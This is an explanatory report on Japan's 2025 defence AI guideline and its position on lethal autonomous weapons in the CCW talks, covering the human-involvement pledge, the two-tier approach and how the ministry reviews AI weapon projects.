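# Japan's defense AI guideline and its position on lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW

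## The Geneva talks, the ministry and the 2025 guideline

In June 2025 Japan's Ministry of Defense issued a guideline for the research and development of military equipment that uses artificial intelligence. It requires officials to check each project for an AI-equipped weapon, before it begins, against the law and Japan's policy on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without a person operating them. The check is based mostly on positions Japanese diplomats have presented in Geneva, where states have debated since 2014 whether and how to restrict such weapons.

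### The convention and its expert group

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is mostly a framework for its protocols, which contain the actual rules. Each protocol deals with one kind of weapon. One bans weapons that wound with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, another bans lasers designed to blind, and others restrict mines and incendiary weapons. A government concerned about a new kind of weapon can propose another protocol instead of a new treaty.

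The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. This gives the big military powers a reason to take part, since they can't be outvoted, but it also means that the talks move only as fast as the least willing states allow. States that wanted complete bans on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions eventually negotiated separate treaties outside the CCW.

In its background chapter, the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* dates the first CCW discussions of LAWS to 2014. Those early meetings were informal. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, which negotiate as well as advise. They discuss what LAWS are, how existing law applies to them, what role people must play in their use, who is responsible for the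 results, and what form any regulation should take.

Two results of these talks matter for Japan's guideline. In November 2019 the states adopted 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to LAWS and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. Another principle ties accountability to a "responsible chain of human command and control", a phrase the ministry later used in its own test for projects. The principles do not ban any weapons and are not legally binding like a treaty. In May 2023 the GGE adopted a report that sets out considerations for prohibitions and restrictions in terms of compliance with the law of armed conflict.

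The GGE has never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Two governments can both declare that they reject lethal autonomous weapons and have quite different machines in mind, so a national pledge is only as clear as the government's own wording.

A second process began in New York in December 2023, when the United Nations General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, adopted an Austrian draft resolution on LAWS. The resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report and member states for their views. Japan replied with a working paper dated 24 May 2024, written for both the report and the CCW talks. The ministry based its guideline on this paper a year later.

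### The law that both sets of papers lean on

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of whether the war itself is justified. Three of its principles come up constantly in the LAWS debate.

- **Distinction.** Fighters may attack only military objectives, and must tell these apart from civilians and civilian objects. A drone crew may strike an army fuel truck but not the school bus behind it in the queue.
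- **Proportionality.** Even an attack on a lawful target is forbidden if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Levelling a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would fail.
- **Precaution.** Those who plan and carry out an attack must take practical steps to spare civilians. If a bridge is a lawful target and commuters cross it all day, the commander should consider striking at night, and should call off the strike if a crowd appears.

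An older rule prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and the CCW's bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers apply the same idea to specific weapons.

The Ministry of Defense turns all four into questions for a project's planners under Requirement A-1, the guideline's test of compliance with international and domestic law. For instance, officials ask whether the concept of the equipment allows it to distinguish military objectives from everything else and attack only those objectives. The ministry acknowledges that A-1 is not specific to AI, but includes it because Japan holds that IHL applies to every weapon, including new technology, and because compliance with IHL has been central to the international debate about such technology.

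Some of the principles are harder to engineer than others. Distinction at least resembles what an image classifier does. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the law has no formula for doing so. Precaution often depends on noticing that circumstances have changed since the attack was planned. This difference is a major reason delegates in Geneva keep discussing the role of people.

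### From the AI strategy to the guideline

The guideline's domestic history begins on 2 July 2024, when the ministry published its first general policy on AI, called in English both the "MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy" and the "Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI". The Japanese text (防衛省 [Ministry of Defense], 2024) cites American interest in AI for command and control and reports of Chinese work on AI-equipped unmanned systems. It also cites two problems from Japan's National Defense Strategy of December 2022. The first is that Japan's future defence depends on whether its forces can adapt to new ways of fighting. The second is that the population is shrinking and ageing quickly, so the forces must get more out of fewer people. The ministry presented AI as one technology that might help with both.

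It was a general policy that listed seven fields for priority use: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analysing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned equipment, cybersecurity, and office work. In a one-page summary, 防衛省 (2024) added the condition that AI only supports human judgment and that the ministry will ensure human involvement whenever it uses AI.

Japan issued its defence AI guideline several years after the United States, Britain and France issued defence AI policies, as Tomida Haruka observed in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Tomida, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity, attributed the timing partly to the ministry's growing number of AI projects and partly to a series of civilian AI policies in Japan. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza had also made AI-enabled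 weapons a subject of debate in the Diet, Japan's parliament. She thought an open statement about risks and human control could ease what she considered unnecessary public worries.

In the strategy, the Ministry of Defense also promised to consider how Japan should implement a "series of commitments" in research and development, and to write guidelines for this purpose. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), an official slide summary from the ministry, quotes this promise. Tomida expected the guidelines to balance safety against innovation. She argued that reluctance to use AI would be a strategic disadvantage where the ministry could reasonably manage the safety concerns, and that clear measures of its requirements would lower the barrier for private companies.

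Defense Minister Nakatani announced the guideline on 6 June 2025. According to the Ministry of Defense's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he repeated the strategy's two reasons, new ways of warfare and a rapidly declining population, and gave the guideline two objectives. The first was to manage risk properly across all of the ministry's research and development programmes. The second was to provide predictability for businesses that want to take part in them, which he expected to bring more AI into equipment.

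So the ministry means the guideline to speed up the use of AI as well as to restrain it. A firm that might spend years on software for an unmanned ship wants to know at the outset which designs the ministry will refuse. But the Japan Times reported that the guideline's effectiveness depends partly on how much AI data involving intellectual property companies disclose during a project.

### Whose document it is, and what it covers

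Readers usually find the guideline on the website of its publisher, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment for the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. Formally, though, the document belongs to the ministry as a whole. The title pages of the Japanese original (防衛省, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*) and the English version name only the ministry. The English version is marked as a provisional translation for reference only, so the Japanese text is the one that counts where the wording matters.

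The guideline is not a statute, but the Ministry of Defense says that those who plan and run projects should comply with it. In the conclusions, the ministry writes that they will design each project flexibly, using the guideline's ideas as a guide. These two statements are somewhat in tension, and the ministry does not specify in the guideline how far a project may deviate from it.

The guideline also covers less than its title suggests. It applies to equipment from the first concept to the end of research and development, but not in ordinary service. It follows the 2024 strategy in defining AI as machine learning software and programs. Read literally, this definition would exclude a weapon that runs entirely on hand-written rules, no matter how little a human had to do with its operation. Requirement A-1 would still apply to such a weapon in substance, since the law does.

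The guideline treats projects that were already running in June 2025 case by case, depending on how far they have progressed. The Ministry of Defense's slides illustrate AI-equipped research with four programmes. Judging by their fiscal years, three of them began before the guideline existed: a long-endurance unmanned submarine (2019 to 2024), AI for unmanned aircraft (2022 to 2027) and an unmanned combat-support vessel (2024 to 2030). The fourth, a system of unmanned ground vehicles, is planned for 2025 to 2027, starting in the same year as the guideline. The tasks sketched for it range from carrying supplies and patients to destroying enemy ground robots.

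### Two international sources

The ministry wanted the guideline to agree with the international talks on LAWS and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, both of which it names in the slides.

The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and by December 2024, according to the Ministry of Defense, 58 states had endorsed it, including Japan. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers every military use of AI, from logistics software to weapons, and asks each endorsing state to take ten measures. The measures include reviewing the legality of military AI, having senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and reducing unintended bias. States should also train users well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting output because a machine produced it. They should test systems throughout their life and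 be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits led by the Netherlands and South Korea, runs alongside the declaration. Japan supported the REAIM outcome document, which confirms that states must use military AI responsibly and within international law. In a working paper for the United Nations on military AI outside LAWS, Japan (2025) strongly backed both initiatives and hoped that more states would join them. It wanted the LAWS talks to stay in the CCW and the wider discussion to complement them.

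The guideline draws on the two sources in different parts. At the start of the guideline's third chapter, the Ministry of Defense writes that it sets the requirements for projects "[b]ased on the LAWS Working Paper", meaning Japan's paper of May 2024. It then restates the paper's two main positions. The first, that Japan will not develop equipment whose use the law forbids, becomes Requirement A-1. The second, that states should not permit lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, becomes Requirement A-2.

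The seven technical tests, Requirement B, draw less directly on the 2024 paper. Their stated purpose links them to it, since they are meant to confirm that a prototype can go on meeting Requirement A in real use. But their content looks much closer to the declaration, covering bias, excessive reliance by operators, reliability and safety mechanisms. The ministry compares the tests with the AI ethics principles of other defence ministries, and its appendix on how to check them draws on a toolkit from the US Department of Defense. The guideline therefore appears to take its conditions for allowing a weapon project from the Geneva talks, and much of its method for responsible development from the United States.

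### What has changed since June 2025

The ministry calls the guideline a living document and promises to update it. It singles out Requirement A-2 as a statement of current policy and says it will consider revising the requirement if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should rely on. As of early December 2026, the ministry appears not to have issued a second version.

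The guideline leaves the details of the review procedures, and the institutions that would run them, to separate rules. The Ministry of Defense summary outlines who sits in the review meetings but does not mention these rules, so it is unclear whether the ministry has written them.

The policy above the guideline has changed. On 27 November 2026 the ministry published a "Defense AI Vision", which revises the strategy of July 2024. The old policy required the ministry to ensure human involvement, while under the new one "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The columnist 小島 (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか 新指針ににじむ人口減少と予算への危機感*, found the 2024 policy somewhat restrained by comparison and read the new one as a move towards much more active use of AI in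 defence. Both readings fit the text, since the ministry wants more AI and has also made the wording on who is responsible for it more explicit.

The fullest account of the new policy is the news site 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). In the policy, the ministry repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and leaves the legality and responsible use of AI-equipped systems to "relevant rules", which presumably include the guideline. Once a system has entered service, a stage the guideline does not cover, the ministry also calls for monitoring, regular re-evaluation and, if necessary, a return to an earlier software version. The same outlet reported that the CCW's parties could not agree to open negotiations on binding rules and will continue drafting a text until 2028. For now, the Geneva talks have produced no finished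 text that would prompt the ministry to rewrite Requirement A-2.

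## What Japan promises not to develop, and what counts as human involvement

Requirement A-2 comes from a promise Japanese diplomats have made in Geneva since 2014. In its working paper of May 2024, Japan (2024) states that it "does not intend to develop" what it calls "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement". How much this rules out depends on what "completely without human involvement" means, because people are involved in every weapon, if only in designing it.

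### The pledge from 2014 to 2024

Japan's promise predates the GGE. According to The Diplomat's *Clash of Killer Robots?*, Ambassador Toshio Sano told the CCW meeting of May 2014 that Japan would not develop "fully autonomous" weapons, though it would continue research on non-lethal autonomous technology for defence. At the GGE in August 2018, Japanese officials repeated that Japan would not develop LAWS and added that "meaningful human control" over weapons should be required.

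Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), a working paper for the GGE, states that the government had "no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". A footnote gives an earlier version of this statement, from April 2016, about "robots with humans out of the loop" that might kill indiscriminately. The government did intend to develop and operate autonomous weapons that remained under meaningful human control, since these would save labour. It also argued that states should not restrict the highly automated weapons already in service, because their designs ensured such control. In its view, the fully autonomous lethal weapons it was forgoing did not yet exist.

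The 2024 wording replaces "fully autonomous" with "completely without human involvement". This fits an argument in the same paper that autonomy is a spectrum and that the degree of autonomy alone is a poor basis for deciding what to prohibit.

Japan's pledge on weapons without human involvement is weaker than its pledge on illegal weapons. It says it "will not conduct research, development, or operation" of weapons whose use the law forbids, but says only that it does not intend to develop weapons without human involvement. That wording does not cover research, or buying and using weapons developed by others. Japan partly addresses this in the paper's next paragraph, where it argues that the international community must not permit the development or use of such weapons. But this is a proposed rule, and until states adopt one, Japan is constrained only by its own policy.

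### One condition or three

The short form of Japan's pledge mentions only human involvement. Japan's description of the weapons that states should not permit adds two phrases, one about judgment and one about command. The Ministry of Defense copied all three phrases into Requirement A-2 almost word for word and wrote matching questions for project reviewers.

| | Wording in the 2024 working paper and in Requirement A-2 | What reviewers ask |
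|---|---|---|
| Involvement | "completely without human involvement" | Is the project something other than a lethal autonomous weapon of this kind? |
| Judgment | no "appropriate level of human judgment" | Does the concept allow such judgment to intervene? |
| Command | no possibility of operation within "a responsible chain of human command and control" | Does the concept ensure operation within such a chain? |

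The three phrases could state one condition or three. If they state one, the later phrases only spell out the first, because a weapon that operates completely without human involvement also operates without human judgment or a chain of command. If they are three conditions joined by "and", the ban applies only to a weapon that meets all three. A single human act, such as a technician switching the weapon on, would then exempt the weapon from the ban, even if nobody had exercised any judgment about the attack.

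The reviewers' questions point to a stricter standard than either reading, because a project needs both judgment and command to get a "yes." The technician's weapon might not match the definition of what Japan forbids, but it would still fail the review question. The ministry does not explain in the guideline whether the definition or the review question should prevail.

The stricter standard makes more sense. Japan wants human involvement considered over a weapon's whole life, and people design, test and buy every weapon, so no weapon is literally "completely without human involvement." The standard must therefore come mainly from the phrases about judgment and command, with "involvement" as the general term for them. The grammar of a provisional translation is limited evidence, but Japan's 2024 paper to the United Nations has the same structure and the same ambiguity.

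### Weapons that fit the description but not the pledge

The Geneva talks cover many more weapons than the pledge does. Japan describes the weapons under discussion as systems that, "once activated", can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force, without "further intervention" from an operator. It took this description from the draft articles it proposed in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The word "further" implies that somebody has already intervened, at least by activating the weapon, so a weapon can fit the description and still involve people a good deal.

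Japan would rather ask which weapons within the description cannot comply with IHL, and what limits the others need, than wait for an agreed definition of LAWS.

The GGE's characterisation of LAWS has also become more precise. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the final version of September 2026 excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. An automatic United Nations transcript of one session records the chair explaining that a particular formation identified by personnel counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of targets from which the system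 selects does not.

Two example weapons show how much the description and the pledge differ. Japan's working papers and the guideline do not discuss either weapon, so the results are an interpretation of the wording, not official policy.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an officer launches one into an area of five kilometres by five, sets it to attack armoured vehicles and gives it thirty minutes. The munition then finds, chooses and strikes a vehicle by itself. This weapon fits Japan's description. It probably fits the GGE's too, since the officer chose a class of targets rather than a particular column. But it seems to fall outside the pledge, because an officer decided on the place, the time limit and the kind of target, and answers to a superior for that decision.

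It is less clear whether the officer's judgment was at an "appropriate level". If the square is empty desert and the officer watched it on video ten minutes ago, it probably was. If a main road full of refugees runs through the square and the last report is from yesterday, the same launch with the same weapon looks much worse. A reviewer who has only a design concept cannot settle this in advance, and can check only whether the design lets an officer set narrow limits and see enough of the area before launch.

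The other example is a rapid-fire gun that a warship carries as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object, its computer classifies it as a threat, and the gun fires without anyone pulling a trigger. Under the GGE on LAWS's rolling text, a weapon can be a LAWS even if it can only destroy objects. In 2019 Japan suggested a narrower focus on weapons designed to kill human beings directly. Although the gun could bring down a crewed aircraft, it shoots at missiles and is not obviously such a weapon, so one might doubt that it uses "lethal force".

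The gun clearly falls outside the pledge, whether or not it counts as lethal, because the captain decides when to turn on automatic mode, knowing whether an attack is likely and whether friendly aircraft are nearby, and can turn it off. Existing guns like this are presumably among the highly automated weapons that Japan wanted to leave unrestricted in 2019.

Singapore's delegate raised a similar case in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. The delegate said that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating. If human involvement meant approving every shot, the gun would be useless, so the human judgment has to come earlier.

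On this interpretation, the pledge rules out very little that an armed force would want to build. A weapon that starts an attack without a commander's decision would break the pledge, but it would also endanger its owners.

### Why Japan wants people involved

Japan does not claim that IHL contains a rule about human involvement. The argument in Japan's 2024 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement.
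2. IHL does place obligations on the parties to a conflict, not on their machines, and only people can be held accountable under it.
3. When a weapon operates completely without human involvement, it may be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for the consequences.
4. Such a weapon may also fail to operate as its users intended, and so harm civilians unexpectedly.
5. Using weapons in compliance with IHL therefore requires human involvement.

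Japan's claim about unintended behaviour is empirical and limited to the present. Japan says that weapons operating completely without human involvement may not be able to ensure compliance with IHL, "at least in the present moment". This part of the argument would be much weaker if a future weapon could tell soldiers from civilians better than any crew.

The claim about accountability does not depend on how well the machine performs, since even a perfect machine cannot stand trial, but it establishes less than it seems to. Japan's 2019 paper assumed that, in general, the state that owns an autonomous weapon would be responsible for violations the weapon caused, just as with conventional weapons. The state would therefore be responsible with either kind of weapon, and only a responsible individual might be missing. An army could designate one by making whoever signs the launch order answerable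 for everything that follows. That rule would give a court somebody to try without giving that person any real influence over the weapon.

Japan's 2024 paper calls the ability of commanders and operators to operate weapons as they intend the most important aspect of human involvement. For this they need sufficient information about the weapon. Japan's position depends on this ability because a signature alone does not mean that a person actually directs the weapon.

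Other delegations also find no explicit rule on human involvement in IHL, but they draw different conclusions. In the September 2026 session that the United Nations transcribed, Israel's delegate objected that IHL does not require a human determination, and wanted the text to focus on lawful outcomes instead of decision-making processes. Denmark's delegate took a view close to Japan's, saying that IHL has no explicit rule but that complying with it always requires some form of human involvement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop IHL, argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC's position seems the easiest to defend because it derives the human role from attackers' existing duty to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons.

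Japan also argues that autonomy has benefits. In 2019 it wrote that autonomous technology could reduce harm to civilians by improving accuracy, take over miscellaneous duties in which people make mistakes, and work long hours without wearing out. In 2024 it added that some autonomous functions could improve compliance with international humanitarian law. It gives no data for these claims. In 2019 it also conceded that states might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

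Japan claims these benefits only for weapons that keep people involved, so they do not contradict the pledge. But they make the argument harder to apply, because if tired crews make mistakes that machines do not, more human involvement is not always safer. Someone then has to work out which decisions people should keep, and Japan's papers offer no method for doing so.

### From control to judgment

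Until 2019 Japan's standard was meaningful human control. The 2019 paper calls it indispensable for lethal weapons, and Japan saw an "effective consensus" in Geneva that it was essential. The 2024 paper does not use the phrase. Its general term is "human involvement", and its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its only explanation is that states use various terms, some with several meanings, and disagree about how to describe the degree of involvement.

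Judgment differs from control. The officer with the loitering munition may judge the situation very well before launch but be unable to call the weapon back afterward. In the session that the United Nations transcribed, Pakistan's delegate similarly distinguished acting with care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to do something. A state that requires only judgment can accept a weapon that no one can stop after launch, as long as the officer who launches it is careful.

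Japan has not gone that far and still insists on a chain of "command and control". It also expects human involvement to provide a way to prevent and correct errors, malfunctions and out-of-control behaviour, which is nearly what it expected of meaningful human control in 2019. Japan's wording has changed more than its demands, although the new wording would make those demands easier to lower.

The GGE tried to have both words. The formula in the December 2025 rolling text is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the GGE on LAWS listed measures to achieve it:

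- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.
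- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

This is much more concrete than anything in A-2, because an engineer could at least begin to design for a time limit or an off switch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair moved the formula from the part of the text on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. The move is consistent with Japan's view that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement.

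Delegates then disputed the order of the words. In August 2026 the draft still required "human judgement and control", which the ICRC (2026) supported. In September the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old order could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan's delegate objected that "control" without the word "human" might mean a machine's control over itself. This reading was plausible, since Finland's delegate spoke in the same session of a system's "self-control" aborting an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a similar request to link "human" to both words.

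Japan's delegate supported the new order, agreeing with the African states that judgment comes before control. The delegate also backed a British proposal to connect the two, so that measures of control carry out a person's judgment. Japan had noted the concern that a determination alone is not enough, which suggests it also does not want an officer to judge carefully but be unable to stop the weapon. The report that the GGE adopted that week includes the requirement of control and human judgment. Türkiye accepted the requirement on the understanding that it does not mean constant direct human control and creates no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript.

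### What designers have to build

The guideline also treats human control as a technical matter. Two of the seven tests in Requirement B concern the operator, and the Ministry of Defense applies them to prototypes whose concept has already passed A-2.

Under B-1, on human responsibility, designers must enable the operator to be involved and exercise control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree. They must also define what the AI does, what the operator does, and what the operator is responsible for. For the ship's gun, they might specify that the computer ranks incoming objects by threat, that only the captain can turn on automatic mode, and that the captain is responsible for having checked the sector for friendly aircraft.

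B-2, on the operator's understanding, has three requirements. Operators must be able to become proficient in how the system behaves and the limits of its performance. The design must include measures against excessive reliance on the system. Operators who notice a malfunction while monitoring the system must have a mechanism to improve it.

The safeguard against over-reliance matters because an operator who approves every suggestion within a second formally counts as human involvement but contributes nothing. The ministry does not prescribe a particular safeguard, but the guideline's appendix lists tools that may help. One is a nine-item questionnaire that measures how much people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations". Another is a guide to designing AI that works together with human operators. A third is software for detecting drift, which occurs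 when the data a system processes in use come to differ from its training data, as when a classifier trained on summer photographs has to work in snow.

A high score on the trust test is good only if the system is reliable, so designers would have to compare the score with how often the system is right. The ministry also sets no figures in B-1 or B-2, such as a minimum time for an operator to decide.

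Still, B-2 addresses two concerns that the campaign group Article 36 raised about the Geneva draft text. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* complained that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects where they use it. It also warned that automation bias could make human decisions merely nominal. On the first concern, however, B-2 refers to understanding the system's behaviour and performance, not the effects of a particular attack.

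### How elastic the terms are

Several delegations worried in September 2026 that the GGE's formula could be read to cover almost anything. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh did not want indirect control to let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria wanted to exclude "nominal or ineffective" involvement. Ukraine's delegate accepted that not fully defining control and judgment can be a deliberate strategy, but warned that some actors could exploit the lack of a full definition to break the law. The delegates were discussing the GGE's text, but "appropriate level" in A-2 is at least as open to interpretation.

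Japan wrote in 2024 that what counts as "meaningful" human involvement may vary with each weapon's characteristics, performance and operational status, and with future technology. It said states should first agree that weapons must remain "human-centric" and reflect human intentions, then exchange good practice on how to achieve this. Its delegate took the same position in September 2026, supporting France's view that what human judgment requires depends on the case.

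Japan is right that the standard has to vary, but it can vary and still have a minimum. Requiring enough time to call off an attack would work for the loitering munition but make the ship's gun unusable, while a rule written for the gun would be far too lax for a weapon that searches an area with people in it. The ICRC argued in the same session that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures in the GGE's list, even though their details will differ and the text sets no maximum area or duration. Japan's answer does not address that argument. Under the guideline, whether a project may go ahead depends partly on what counts as "appropriate", but the ministry gives no example of a level of human judgment that would be too low.

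## From the two-tier approach to the review of a project

Japan also supports the two-tier approach in Geneva, which is easier to turn into a procedure than "appropriate" judgment. Under it, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest so that armed forces use them within the law. The approach does not settle which weapons belong in which tier, so a government can support it without agreeing to ban much.

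### Where Japan draws the line

In November 2022 Japan called the two categories useful. Four months later, its disarmament ambassador told the GGE that there was "no objection" to the two-tier approach in the sense of sorting weapons into those to prohibit and those to regulate (Ogasawara, 2023, *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichiro Ogasawara*). He wanted states to sort weapons by how well they conform to IHL, whatever their degree of autonomy, and thought it undesirable to single them out using labels such as "fully autonomous" or "partially autonomous".

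On this view, a robot that shoots at anything warm belongs in the first tier, even though it has hardly any intelligence. A much more autonomous system that hunts submarines in empty ocean might belong in the second.

Japan has not kept strictly to this line. In its 2024 working paper, Japan says states must not permit weapons that cannot comply with IHL or weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The second criterion is separate from the first and is at least partly a test of autonomy. Japan could reply that weapons operating without human involvement can't reliably comply with IHL at present either, but then it would have had little need to list them separately.

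The tension is more obvious in the Japanese text of the guideline. In Requirement A-2, the Ministry of Defense still uses the term 完全自律型 ("fully autonomous"), the kind of label Ogasawara had advised against. The English translation omits the term.

### What the draft articles would prohibit and require

Japan's most detailed version of the two-tier approach is *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a joint proposal with Australia, Canada, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States. The prohibitions are in Article 1, which bars anyone from designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or spread terror among them, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

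The word "invariably" makes the second prohibition narrow, since it would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten. The rest of Article 1 might still prohibit that weapon, because it allows states to develop only weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control as distinction and proportionality require. To meet that standard, developers should test the weapon rigorously, review its legality and consider building in precautions. These include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, for instance through a self-destruct mechanism.

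Articles 2 to 6 mostly concern the people who use the weapon:

- Article 2 requires them to rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on the expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation.
- Article 3, on distinction, requires an intention to strike military objectives, and a weapon reliable enough to keep its force on them.
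- Article 4, on proportionality, forbids a commander to use the weapon after judging that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders should consider who will be in the area while the weapon is operating and how well its software identifies targets.
- Article 5, on precaution, suggests changing the time or place of an attack, warning civilians and monitoring the weapon.
- Article 6, on accountability, calls for training, a responsible chain of command, understandable controls, and the reporting and investigation of incidents.

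Article 7 adds that none of this creates a new legal obligation.

The group behind the articles has grown, and no member has left. Poland joined in May 2023. For the version issued in 2024, Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Czechia became the eleventh member in 2025, according to the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The group consists of the United States and ten of its allies, so its membership is weak evidence of how much support the proposal would get from the CCW's other parties.

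### Sorting two invented projects

The ministry's procedure resembles the two-tier approach. One test can stop a project, and projects that continue face further tests. Two hypothetical projects show how the procedure works.

The first project is an unmanned combat aircraft that flies ahead of a crewed fighter. Its machine learning software searches camera and radar data for mobile missile launchers and flags them as possible targets. The fighter's pilot approves or rejects each one. The second is a program that forecasts how much fuel and how many spare parts an air base will need next month.

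The Ministry of Defense first sorts projects by whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system to which the equipment belongs. The forecasting program is low-risk because its output affects no such function. The aircraft's output does affect one, since a proposal can lead to a missile launch. The pilot's approval probably makes no difference at this stage, because the AI only has to affect the weapon, not control it.

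The aircraft now goes to the legal and policy review. Strictly speaking, it becomes a "high-risk AI-equipped system" only if it passes.

Software that ranks intelligence reports for staff officers, who later choose targets from them, would be harder to classify. It influences attacks only through people's decisions, and it may not be connected to any weapon. The ministry does not define "affect" precisely enough to settle whether such software qualifies. In 2023 Ogasawara said states still had to discuss how IHL applies to decision support for targeting. A year later Japan wanted to keep discussion of such tools separate from the LAWS talks. If officials read "affect" narrowly, the software would undergo neither review, even though a bad ranking could send many crews to the wrong targets.

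### The legal and policy review

This review takes place before the project begins, while the aircraft is still a concept. The office that would run the project answers questions about the aircraft's planned functions and expected uses at the meeting where the ministry makes its overall decisions on AI-equipped systems.

Under the English translation of Requirement A-1, a project must not be "non-compliant" with international and domestic law. The Ministry of Defense's Japanese original is closer to "not something for which compliance cannot be ensured", which is a somewhat stricter test because serious doubt about compliance would count against a project.

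Reviewers put five questions under A-1. For the aircraft, they might go like this:

1. Does the concept include measures against unnecessary suffering? This depends mainly on the warhead, and the AI hardly matters.
2. Can the aircraft distinguish military objectives and attack only those? A launcher on a truck can look like a mobile crane, so the office might propose that camera and radar must agree before the software suggests a target.
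3. Are there measures to prevent attacks with excessive civilian harm? The software can't weigh lives against military advantage, but it could show the pilot every building within the blast radius.
4. Can people take precautions right up to the attack? The pilot might need a way to divert the missile if a bus stops beside the launcher.
5. Could the forces use the aircraft in accordance with the rest of IHL, other international law and domestic law?

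These questions are stricter than the first tier of the draft articles. Article 1 prohibits a design that would always cause excessive harm, whereas A-1 requires measures to prevent such harm. An aircraft that would be lawful over an empty desert could therefore fail A-1 if its designers had planned no precautions for use elsewhere. In effect, the ministry has moved part of the regulatory tier into the test a project must pass before it can start.

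The pilot's approval should satisfy A-2, which requires human judgment and a chain of command, as long as the radio link works. The office also has to explain what the aircraft does when an enemy jams the link. If the aircraft flies home, that raises no problem. If it goes on attacking any launchers it finds, the reviewers must decide whether the pilot's earlier decision to send it there involved enough human judgment.

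This problem arises in a real project. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defense (防衛省) invited start-ups to propose AI for an unmanned aircraft that will work with Japan's next fighter. The aircraft must be able to understand its surroundings, judge and act appropriately even if instructions are cut off, and explain the basis for its judgments to the pilot. This does not necessarily mean that it could attack without instructions, but a reviewer would want that distinction stated in writing.

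If the concept fails, the ministry cancels the research and development. The guideline does not mention a second attempt, though the office could presumably return with a different concept.

### The technical review and self-assessment

If the aircraft passes, a panel of the ministry's own AI specialists checks it against Requirement B before the project starts and again before design approval, testing and operation. Officials are also supposed to keep confirming Requirement A at these milestones, so a concept that met it on paper could still fall short of it as a prototype.

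B-1 and B-2 concern the pilot's responsibility and understanding. The other five tests concern the machine and the people who build it.

B-3, on fairness, requires clear standards for the training data and a check that bias stays within an acceptable level. Some of the software tools the Ministry of Defense suggests for B-3 were made to detect discrimination by race, gender or age, but the aircraft is more likely to have another kind of bias. If its training pictures show launchers in fields and civilian trucks only on roads, it may mistake a farmer's truck in a field for a launcher.

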